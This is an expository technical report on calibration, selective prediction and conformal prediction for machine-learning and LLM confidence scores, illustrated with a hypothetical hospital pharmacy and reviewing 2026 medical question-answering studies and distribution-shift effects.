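# Calibration, Selective Reliability and Conformal Coverage in Confidence-Based Deployment

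## What do calibration, selective reliability and conformal coverage each promise?

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an answer, and a higher number should mean the answer is more likely to be right. Operators want such scores because these systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. The score has three established uses. Calibration makes it readable as a probability, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. Selective prediction uses it to decide which answers to give and which to withhold or hand to a person. Conformal prediction uses scores to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a rate the operator picks in advance, such as 90%.

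These ideas predate large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Glenn Brier published a way to grade probability forecasts in 1950, Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to answer dates from 1957, and Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik proposed the original form of conformal prediction in 1998. Interest has since moved towards using confidence scores in practice. In *Confidence as Control*, a survey of LLM research, Li, Zhou and colleagues observe that most studies have dealt with estimating confidence, while the key question in deployed systems is how confidence should govern behavior.

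### One score, three uses

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs a model that answers multiple-choice questions from staff, with four options each. For every question the model assigns a probability to each option, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The option with the highest probability becomes the answer, and its probability serves as the confidence score. (The pharmacy is imaginary, but the arithmetic carries over to real systems.)

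The pharmacy could print the score next to the answer, so that a nurse who reads "84%" can decide how carefully to double-check. This is useful only if the percentage is accurate. It could instead hide the score and send any question that scores below 0.8 to a pharmacist. This depends on the order of the scores, because wrong answers have to score lower than right ones. Or it could replace the single answer with a short list of options, designed to include the right one 90% of the time. This depends on a cut-off that lets the right option through that often.

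An LLM has more than one possible confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to the words it outputs, the confidence it states when a user asks for it ("I am 80% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or refusing. A model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. The pharmacy example uses probabilities throughout.

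### Calibration

The standard definition appears in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. In words: among answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Nobody can check this exactly from a finite sample, because a continuous score hardly ever takes the same value twice. So people sort answers into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Say the pharmacy does this for 200 questions whose answers it already knows. To keep the sums short, all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

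| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0150 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |

The last column adds up to 0.0525. That sum is the expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of how far a model is from calibration:

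$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. On average, the pharmacy model's confidence differs from its accuracy by about five percentage points. The model is underconfident in the bottom row and overconfident in the others, and the absolute value stops these errors from cancelling.

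A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The pharmacy model gets 160 of its 200 questions right. If the screen showed 0.80 beside every answer, the ECE would be zero, but the nurses could not use the score to tell which 40 answers were wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a similar example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a population of answers, and it is separate from accuracy.

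Binning can also hide calibration error. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the binned ECE never exceeds the true ECE, which is calculated without bins, but can fall far below it. In their example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, an event always happens for the middle half of them and never for the rest, and the score rises with the input from just under 0.5 to just over 0.5. Each score value belongs to a single input, so the true frequency at that value is 0 or 1. Since the score is always about 0.5, the true ECE is one half. But with two bins that meet at 0.5, the event happens half the time in each bin, and the binned ECE is close to zero.

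When a model's scores are off, the most common repair is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each option, known as a logit, and a function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before that step. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

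If the four options have logits of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged, are 0.79, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. At $T = 1.5$ they become 0.63, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09 (the sum exceeds 1 because of rounding). A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence by flattening the probabilities, while one below 1 sharpens them. The options keep their order, so the model's answer and accuracy do not change. To find $T$, engineers search for the value that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on a held-out set of labelled examples not used in training. The negative log-likelihood is a penalty that grows as the probability on the right answer shrinks.

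Guo and colleagues tested image and document classifiers and found ECEs of 4% to 10% in most cases. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorts small photos into 100 classes. It also beat more elaborate methods on the image tasks overall.

These measurements come without a guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if scores vary continuously, no finite sample can certify a low ECE without assumptions about the data, and no one-to-one rescaling of the scores, including temperature scaling, can ensure one. If engineers replace each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, however, the expected ECE is at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$ for $K$ bins and $n$ held-out examples, or about 7 percentage points for 10 bins and 1,000 examples. The score can then take only $K$ possible values. The binned version of ECE can also be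 certified, but the margin is wide in small samples. With 200 questions, the margin is 0.17 at 95% confidence, so the pharmacy, which measured 0.05, could claim only that its binned ECE is below about 0.23.

Few developers even publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. The earlier GPT-4 report did include them.

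### Selective prediction

A selective classifier is an ordinary classifier plus a rule for when to keep quiet. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule as a threshold $\theta$ on a confidence score $\kappa(x)$: if $\kappa(x) \ge \theta$, the system outputs the classifier's answer $f(x)$, and otherwise it outputs "don't know". Two numbers describe the result. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives:

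$$\text{answer rate} = \Pr(\kappa(X) \ge \theta), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\Pr(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } \kappa(X) \ge \theta)}{\Pr(\kappa(X) \ge \theta)}.$$

Selective reliability, the aim of all this, is a low selective risk. The pharmacy can read both numbers off its 200 questions.

| Threshold | Answers given | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 50% | 9 | 9.0% |
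| 0.85 | 150 | 75% | 19 | 12.7% |
| 0.70 | 180 | 90% | 31 | 17.2% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100% | 40 | 20.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against answer rate, with one point for each threshold. Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" for the share of inputs answered, while papers on conformal prediction use it for the probability that a prediction set contains the right answer. A system with 90% coverage in the selective sense answers 90% of its inputs, but those answers could all be wrong. From here on, "coverage" has only the conformal meaning, except in the name of the curve.

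On a good curve, risk drops a lot when the system leaves a few inputs unanswered. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and it misclassified about 6.5% of images. When the system answered 96% of test images, the error rate was 4.9%, and when it answered 79%, the rate was 0.9%. They used the network's highest softmax output as the score and pointed out that, for this purpose, the score only has to rank answers coherently and need not be a probability.

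The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pharmacy's 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones form 6,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 3,823 of them and ties in 1,534, so the AUROC is (3,823 + 767) / 6,400, or 0.72. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, but it can make calibration much worse. In this report, "discrimination" means ranking ability, as distinct from calibration.

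AUROC summarizes the whole ranking in one number, but an operator who plans to answer 90% of questions cares mostly about one point on the curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, caution that a higher AUROC doesn't always come with a better curve. They compare each point with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer outranks every wrong one. With that ordering, the pharmacy model, which is right on 80% of questions, would make no errors up to an answer rate of 80%. At an answer rate of 90%, its accuracy would be 0.80/0.90, or 88.9%. Its actual accuracy in the table is 82.8%, about six points lower.

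A single confidence score can both track a model's error rate and predict when the model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first computed temperature-scaled confidence for the model's answers and found a correlation of −0.97 with the error rate across confidence bins. In a later phase, GPT-4o could abstain, and the same confidence was the best single predictor of when it did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, a threshold that no operator had set.

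### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The operator first picks a tolerable error rate $\alpha$, say 0.1, then follows four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is high when candidate $y$ fits input $x$ badly. The pharmacy uses 1 minus the model's probability for the option.
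2. Take $n$ held-out questions and compute the score of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from low to high. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, score every candidate and keep all those at or below $\hat{q}$.

With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. Suppose the 19 sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.91. The 18th is 0.74, so the pharmacy keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.74 = 0.26$. The nurse sees one option if the probabilities for a new question are 0.79, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and two if they are 0.41, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.07.

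The set can be empty, as it would be if all four options had a probability of 0.25. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, used the same score at $\alpha = 0.1$ on an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier and got an average set size of 0.91, so some sets must have been empty.

At the other extreme, a held-out set can be too small for the chosen error rate. With eight held-out questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position in step 3 is $\lceil 8.1 \rceil = 9$, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the prediction set contains every candidate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that coverage holds trivially in this case. A finite threshold for 90% coverage requires at least nine held-out questions.

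The recipe also works when the model predicts a number, such as the days until a patient goes home. The score can be the distance between the prediction and the truth, and the prediction set is then an interval that extends $\hat{q}$ days on either side of the prediction.

The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with probability at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

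Here is the full proof for the pharmacy. Let $S_1, \dots, S_{19}$ be the scores of the right answers to the held-out questions, and let $S_{20}$ be the score of the right answer to the new question. The pharmacy can't compute $S_{20}$ because it doesn't know the right answer, but $S_{20}$ still has a definite value. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

By step 4, the right answer is in the set exactly when $S_{20}$ is no higher than the 18th smallest of the 19 held-out scores. This is equivalent to $S_{20}$ ranking among the lowest 18 of all 20 scores. If $S_{20}$ has rank 18 or lower, at most 17 held-out scores lie below it, so it is no higher than the 18th smallest of them. If it has rank 19 or 20, at least 18 held-out scores lie below it, so it is higher than the 18th smallest.

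If the new question is no different in kind from the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance of a rank from 1 to 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this chance.

For other values of $n$, the rounding in step 3 raises coverage slightly above $1 - \alpha$. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact coverage as $b/(n+1)$, where $b$ is the position from step 3. With 100 held-out questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 91/101, or 90.1%. Without ties, coverage never exceeds $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$.

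Only the step about equally likely ranks needs an assumption. It assumes that the 20 question-answer pairs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as cards from a shuffled deck, even though each draw affects the next. Questions from spring and a question from autumn may well not be exchangeable if the hospital has changed its drug list in between.

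The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate or the model to be any good. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem for any score function, even when the model fits the data extremely poorly. But the score function must be fixed before the held-out questions are used. If the pharmacy fitted its temperature on the same 19 questions, their scores would depend on their own answers in a way that the new question's score does not, and the 20 scores would no longer be interchangeable. Dabah and Tirer therefore fitted the temperature on one batch of examples and the conformal threshold on another. Researchers call both batches a "calibration set", which makes it easy to use the same batch for both steps by mistake.

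### Who could be misled

Each of these promises is an average, and someone who reads it as a statement about the answer on the screen can go wrong.

Calibration averages over all the inputs that share a confidence score. In the pharmacy's second row, 40 of the 50 answers were right. Suppose recalibration has corrected their score from 0.85 to 0.80, so the row is now perfectly calibrated. Perhaps 24 of the 25 answers about doses were right, but only 16 of the 25 about drug interactions. A nurse who asks only about interactions then sees "80%" but gets right answers 64% of the time. A nurse who asks only about doses sees the same score and double-checks answers that are right 96% of the time.

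Selective risk is the average error rate of the answers that pass the threshold, and answers that only just pass are wrong more often than that average. At a threshold of 0.85, the pharmacy's selective risk is 12.7%, but the error rate among answers scoring exactly 0.85 is 20%. Selective risk also means little without the answer rate. A hospital manager could attribute an error rate of 9% to the model alone, when achieving it required sending half of the questions to a pharmacist.

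Conformal coverage averages over more than calibration and selective reliability do. It covers all new inputs together, so its full name is marginal coverage, as opposed to conditional coverage for a particular kind of input. A nurse who sees a list with a single option may conclude that this option is right with 90% probability, but the theorem does not support that conclusion. The 90% is also an average over the held-out sets that the pharmacy might have drawn, whereas the pharmacy draws only one and keeps the threshold computed from it. If questions are independent and scores have no ties, the true coverage of that threshold falls below 80% whenever at least 18 of the 19 held-out scores are in the lowest 80% of the score distribution. The chance of this is about 8%, so roughly one in twelve pharmacies that followed the recipe correctly would have less than 80% coverage. With a larger held-out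 set, the true coverage varies less from one draw to another.

### The usual account of the tension

Descriptions of LLM deployment often present the three aims as conflicting. *Confidence-Based Risk Management*, a web guide on the same site as the survey by Li and colleagues, calls them complementary objectives that are "often in tension". It recommends combining them by calibrating the scores, detecting made-up claims, applying conformal filtering and training models to abstain, and it warns about each aim.

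The guide warns that calibration does not by itself prevent mistakes on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those used to train and test the model. Its warning about selective reliability is that flagging too many answers as uncertain makes the system less useful. According to the guide, conformal methods provide formal guarantees whatever the distribution of the data, but "they require well-calibrated nonconformity measures."

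## What happens when all three are measured on the same model?

Researchers rarely take all three measurements on one model. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) reports all three for two small models that anyone can download, each with about 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a version of Meta's Llama 2 extended for Arabic.

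Both models were tested on the same two sets of questions. The English test has 2,816 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with four options each. The Arabic test has 4,927 questions from MedAraBench, most with four options and the rest with five or six. The tests differ in subject and level and are not translations of each other, so a gap between English and Arabic results may have nothing to do with language. Comparing the two models on the same test is safer.

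The confidence score works as it did in the pharmacy. Mariya took the probability that the model's reply would begin with each option letter and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. To compute AUROC and choose which questions to answer, Mariya ranked answers by the margin between the raw scores of the top two options. Ranking by the highest probability gave much the same results.

To measure calibration, Mariya fitted a temperature on a random half of the questions, computed the ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The conformal tests used 100 random splits, each with a quarter of the questions for fitting the temperature, another quarter for setting the conformal threshold, and the remaining half for testing the prediction sets.

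| Model and test | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | AUROC | Share of options in sets at 90% coverage | Error rate, all answered | Error rate, top 20% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.386 | 0.068 | 0.734 | 63% | 0.439 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.486 | 0.035 | 0.646 | 78% | 0.570 | 0.354 |
| Jais, English | 0.242 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 86% | 0.631 | 0.448 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.309 | 0.042 | 0.579 | 89% | 0.692 | 0.543 |

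On the English test, Jais has a lower ECE than Qwen both before and after scaling, but it does worse on every other measure in the table. Choosing between them on ECE alone would therefore favor Jais, even though it gets 63% of the questions wrong.

### Why a nearly useless score can have a small ECE

Before scaling, both models were badly overconfident. Qwen had a confidence above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and only 66% of those answers were right. Correcting this took very high temperatures for Qwen, 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic, compared with 3.4 and 5.7 for Jais. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. It did not change the AUROCs or the error rates in the table, because dividing every raw score by the same number keeps the margins in the same order.

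Jais gets 31% of the Arabic questions right, and its scaled scores are close to 31% for nearly every answer, like the pharmacy screen that always showed 0.80 and had an ECE of zero. In one test split of 2,464 Arabic questions, 1,054 answers had an average confidence of 0.27, and 24% were right. Another 1,368 averaged 0.33, and 35% were right. Only 42 had higher confidence, averaging 0.42, and about half were right. The scores are close to the actual accuracy, but they vary so little that a reader has little basis for trusting one answer more than another.

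Qwen's scaled scores on the English test spread out much further. Among 180 answers with an average confidence of 0.36, 32% were right, and among 169 answers with an average of 0.83, 92% were right. The second group is the one an operator would most want to find, but it adds to Qwen's ECE because its accuracy is nine points higher than its average confidence.

Jais also favored option C, choosing it for 60% of the Arabic questions although it was right for only 24%. Some of this bias came from how Mariya combined Latin and Arabic spellings of the option letters. When Mariya counted only Latin letters, the share of C answers fell to 29%, but accuracy, raw ECE and AUROC barely changed, so the bias alone does not explain why the confidence score is so weak.

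### What the prediction sets contained

Mariya tested conformal prediction in 24 settings: two models, two languages, raw and scaled probabilities, and coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. Average coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all of them, even for Jais in Arabic.

This was almost inevitable because Mariya drew the held-out and test questions at random from the same pool, which makes them exchangeable. The result is a good check that the method works as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's questions next year will resemble this year's. The 0.006 gap is also between the target and an average over 100 splits, but an operator gets only one split. For Qwen in English, the 95% interval for a single split at the 90% target ran from 0.860 to 0.935.

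Set size varied far more than coverage. At the 90% target, Qwen's scaled sets held an average of 2.5 of the four English options, while Jais's Arabic sets held 89% of the options. A rule that ignored the question and kept each option with 90% probability would also have 90% coverage, with sets that held 90% of the options on average. Jais's sets were about one percentage point smaller than that.

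Two thirds of those Arabic sets contained every option. Full sets count towards coverage but don't narrow down the answer. Mariya's figures imply that when a Jais set in Arabic excluded at least one option, it contained the right answer only about 70% of the time. For Qwen in English, where a quarter of the scaled sets were full, the same calculation gives 87%.

One-option sets most resemble an ordinary answer. For Qwen in English, they were right 83.8% of the time with raw probabilities and 86.7% with scaled ones. In Arabic, the figures were 70.8% and 78.1%. All four are below 90%, which the marginal guarantee allows. Coverage also varied by subject. With scaled probabilities, it dropped to 81% for English microbiology questions and 78% for Arabic surgery questions, although these groups had only 74 and 128 questions.

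Temperature scaling hardly changed the average set size, but it made one-option sets less common (23% of Qwen's English sets, down from 30%). A later section covers how the score affects the sets.

### What withholding answers achieved

Qwen's confidence was useful on the English test. Its error rate was 0.439 when it answered every question and 0.386 when it answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about. At 60%, 40% and 20%, the error rate was 0.308, 0.217 and 0.098.

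So an operator who wanted an error rate below 10% would have to send about four fifths of the questions elsewhere. Nearly half of the withheld answers, about 1,070 out of 2,250, would have been right. With Jais in Arabic, even the most confident fifth of the answers were wrong more often than right.

Mariya tested two small models with one prompt each and ran both in 4-bit precision, a compressed format that saves memory but may alter the probabilities. The questions come from exams, which are tidier than real clinical cases. Mariya, the sole author, has limited Arabic and had no fluent reader check the Arabic questions. The exact numbers probably won't transfer to other models, but the separation between the three measurements might. Several larger comparisons from 2026 are relevant to whether it does.

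### Do larger comparisons agree?

Testoni and Calixto (2026) come closest to measuring all three on the same model in *Mind the Gap*, a study from the EACL language-processing conference. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties. Their main confidence measure was semantic entropy, which they calculated by putting each question to the model ten times and measuring how much the answers varied in meaning. They did not apply temperature scaling.

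The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, but it was among the worst calibrated. In a second run with more varied sampling, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had the same ECE, 0.040, but AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.708. DeepSeek-R1-70B had both the highest AUROC in that run, 0.898, and the highest ECE, 0.119. Mariya's finding therefore isn't limited to 7-billion-parameter models or to rescaled scores.

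Comparing different models leaves open whether calibration can change while AUROC stays the same. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, giving 1,552 questions from Spain's medical residency exam to Gemma-3-27B and to MedGemma-27B, the same model with extra medical training. MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower, while its AUROC differed by 0.002, well within the margin of error. The extra training had made the model less confident in general without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

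ECE and AUROC also depend on the choice of confidence score. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight scores on twelve models that answer questions about medical images. For Molmo-72B, the probability of the chosen option letter had the best AUROC, 0.598, with an ECE of 0.346. On the same questions, a score based on the spread of repeated answers had a better ECE, 0.108, but a worse AUROC, 0.550.

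In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) concluded that better ranking comes with worse calibration, based on 347,496 answers by six models that write out their reasoning. Their evidence is thin. The method with the best AUROC, 0.672, had an ECE of 0.160, while the one with the best ECE, 0.148, had an AUROC of 0.670. The AUROC difference of 0.002 is negligible when the averages for individual models vary by 0.03 or more, so the second method was effectively the best on both measures. The results are more consistent with ranking and calibration varying separately than with a trade-off between them.

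A single system can do well on both calibration and selective reliability, at least on some tasks. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, doesn't write text but returns a choice from fixed options, with a probability for each. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran it on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. On the 22 multiple-choice datasets, its ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 pooled answers, with no rescaling by the researchers. Its confidence was also useful for selection. When Jev sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, its accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% on the half it was most confident about.

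Even here, ECE was a poor guide to selective accuracy. Jev's ECE was 0.077 on a dataset of news articles, slightly better than the 0.087 on the bank messages, and its overall accuracy was higher, at 88.5%. But on the half of the articles where Jev was most confident, its accuracy was 95.3%, lower than on the same share of the bank messages.

Jev also produced the reverse of the Jais result, with excellent ranking but poor calibration. In a small test of 116 messages, some of which tried to hijack an AI system, it almost always gave attacks a higher probability than harmless messages, with an AUROC of 0.982. (This AUROC compares attacks with harmless messages, not right answers with wrong ones.) But the probabilities were too low, with an ECE of 0.236, and the default cut-off of 0.5 would have missed half of the attacks.

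Good results on single questions did not carry over to sequences of decisions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, Jev's average confidence was 0.70 when it chose an optimal move and 0.69 when it did not.

Accuracy seems to explain part of the pattern. In Mariya's table, AUROC, set size and error rate after selection all follow the order of the models' accuracy, but ECE doesn't. Fazla and colleagues likewise found that confidence scores were least informative on the types of medical image where models made the most mistakes, which is where a hospital would need them most. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.2-3B had the best ranking in Testoni and Calixto's main test despite having the lowest accuracy of the Llama models.

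Of these larger teams, only Testoni and Calixto also tested prediction sets, and their coverage varied more around the target than Mariya's. With a target of 90%, three models with about 70 billion parameters reached 85.5%, 90.1% and 93.8%. The sets averaged only 1.08 to 1.40 options out of four, since these models are far more accurate than Qwen or Jais. Chance is unlikely to explain the 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B, because with 1,920 held-out questions and 870 test questions, random variation should move coverage by only about one percentage point.

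Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and to poor generalization from the held-out questions to the test questions. Overconfidence can't break the guarantee by itself. Mariya's raw Qwen scores, for example, were very overconfident but still reached 90.5% coverage in English. A difference between the held-out and test questions could break it, and nothing in the design ensured that the two sets were exchangeable, because Testoni and Calixto took the held-out questions from a separate validation file.

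## Why does a calibrated model still make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs?

The web guide's warning that calibration alone does not prevent mistakes on unfamiliar inputs is correct for two reasons. First, calibration allows one in ten answers scored 0.9 to be wrong, on any kind of input, and the score doesn't show which ones. Second, a model is calibrated for a particular population of inputs, so it can lose its calibration when that population changes, even if the model stays the same.

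Suppose the pharmacy model is perfectly calibrated and gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9. About 100 of those answers will be wrong, as calibration requires. If only 20 were wrong, the model would be underconfident.

### The same score on a different mix of questions

Now suppose that some of these questions are familiar, meaning they resemble the model's training data, and the rest are not. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, the model is right on 95% of familiar questions and 45% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy at that confidence then depends on what fraction of those answers are to familiar questions.

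| Unfamiliar share of 1,000 answers scored 0.9 | Errors on familiar questions | Errors on unfamiliar questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 10% | 45 | 55 | 90% |
| 50% | 25 | 275 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 550 | 45% |

The model is calibrated at a score of 0.9 when 10% of the questions are unfamiliar, but the same model's accuracy at that score is only 0.70 when 50% are unfamiliar. If a share $u$ of the questions is unfamiliar, the accuracy at that score is $0.95 - 0.5u$, which equals 0.9 only when $u = 0.1$.

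Like the earlier 80% score that covered both doses and drug interactions, the score was wrong for both kinds of question even in the calibrated case. It was 5 points too low for the 90% of questions that were familiar and 45 points too high for the unfamiliar 10%, which accounted for more than half of the mistakes.

If the mix settles at half familiar and half unfamiliar questions, the pharmacy could relabel the score as 0.7 and be calibrated again. Nurses would see a lower number next to every answer, but the model would still get 55% of the unfamiliar questions wrong.

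### Kinds of shift, and which of them reweighting repairs

In the example, only the mix of inputs changed, which researchers call covariate shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define it as $q(x) \ne p(x)$ with $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$, where $p$ is the old population and $q$ is the new one. An input $x$ may appear more or less often than before, but each possible answer $y$ is still as likely to be correct for that input.

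The standard repair is to count each held-out example with a weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, so that inputs which have become more common count for more. For any loss $\ell$, such as the negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(X,Y)] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_p[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)].$$

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives a theorem that, for the losses used in calibration, the weighted average over old examples equals the plain average over new ones. In the pharmacy, the weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for a familiar question and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for an unfamiliar one. Applying these weights to 1,000 held-out answers scored 0.9 gives an accuracy of 70%. The pharmacy can therefore correct its score without knowing the right answers to any new questions, as long as it can tell how the mix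 of questions has changed.

Sometimes the frequency of each answer changes instead. Suppose a model estimates the probability of flu from a patient's symptoms. In summer 10% of patients have flu and in winter 40% do, but flu causes the same symptoms all year. This is label shift, where $q(y) \ne p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. To correct a summer estimate for winter, we multiply its odds by six, because the overall odds of flu have risen from 1/9 to 2/3. A patient whose summer probability was 20%, or odds of 1/4, now has odds of 3/2 and a probability of 60%.

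The clinic can find the winter frequency of flu without new diagnoses. If the model flags 90% of flu patients and 10% of the others, and it now flags 42% of all patients, the share $f$ of patients with flu satisfies $0.9f + 0.1(1-f) = 0.42$, which gives $f = 0.4$. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) covers estimating weights for many classes at once.

The plausibility of label shift depends on whether the label causes the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, so Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) rejects the assumption for weather forecasting, because the input, today's atmosphere, leads to the label, tomorrow's rain.

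Reweighting can't correct for a change in which answer is right for a given input. If the hospital replaces its first-choice drug for an infection, a question about the first-choice drug has the same wording but a new right answer. The held-out examples of that question all have the old answer, however they are weighted. Collecting new questions without answers doesn't reveal the change either, because they look the same as the old ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas call it hopeless to reason about uncertainty in a new population without some information about the type of shift.

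### What happened to image and text classifiers

In the classic large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions of it. For photos, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted photos, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. Scaling still did better than no scaling on the photos. On a dataset of ad clicks, the researchers swapped categories at random to imitate changes over time. A temperature that had fit the original data well then gave a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and outcome) than no scaling.

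In another test, classifiers trained on handwritten digits received images from a different dataset, so none of the possible answers was right. Most methods still produced confident answers. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were the most robust method overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. However, even ensembles became less reliable as the inputs shifted further from the training data.

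### Does LLM calibration carry over to new tasks?

LLMs have the same problem when the temperature is fitted on a different kind of data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions. For a version of Llama 3.1, the ECE was 0.178 without scaling. A temperature fitted on the same kind of question cut it to 0.022, while one fitted on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, raised it to 0.251. The Alpaca temperature also raised the ECE of Vicuna-7B from 0.058 to 0.095, but it lowered that of OLMo-2-7B (0.112 to 0.061) and, slightly, Mistral-7B (0.335 to 0.274). An operator can't tell whether a temperature fitted on other data has helped without labelled examples from the new task.

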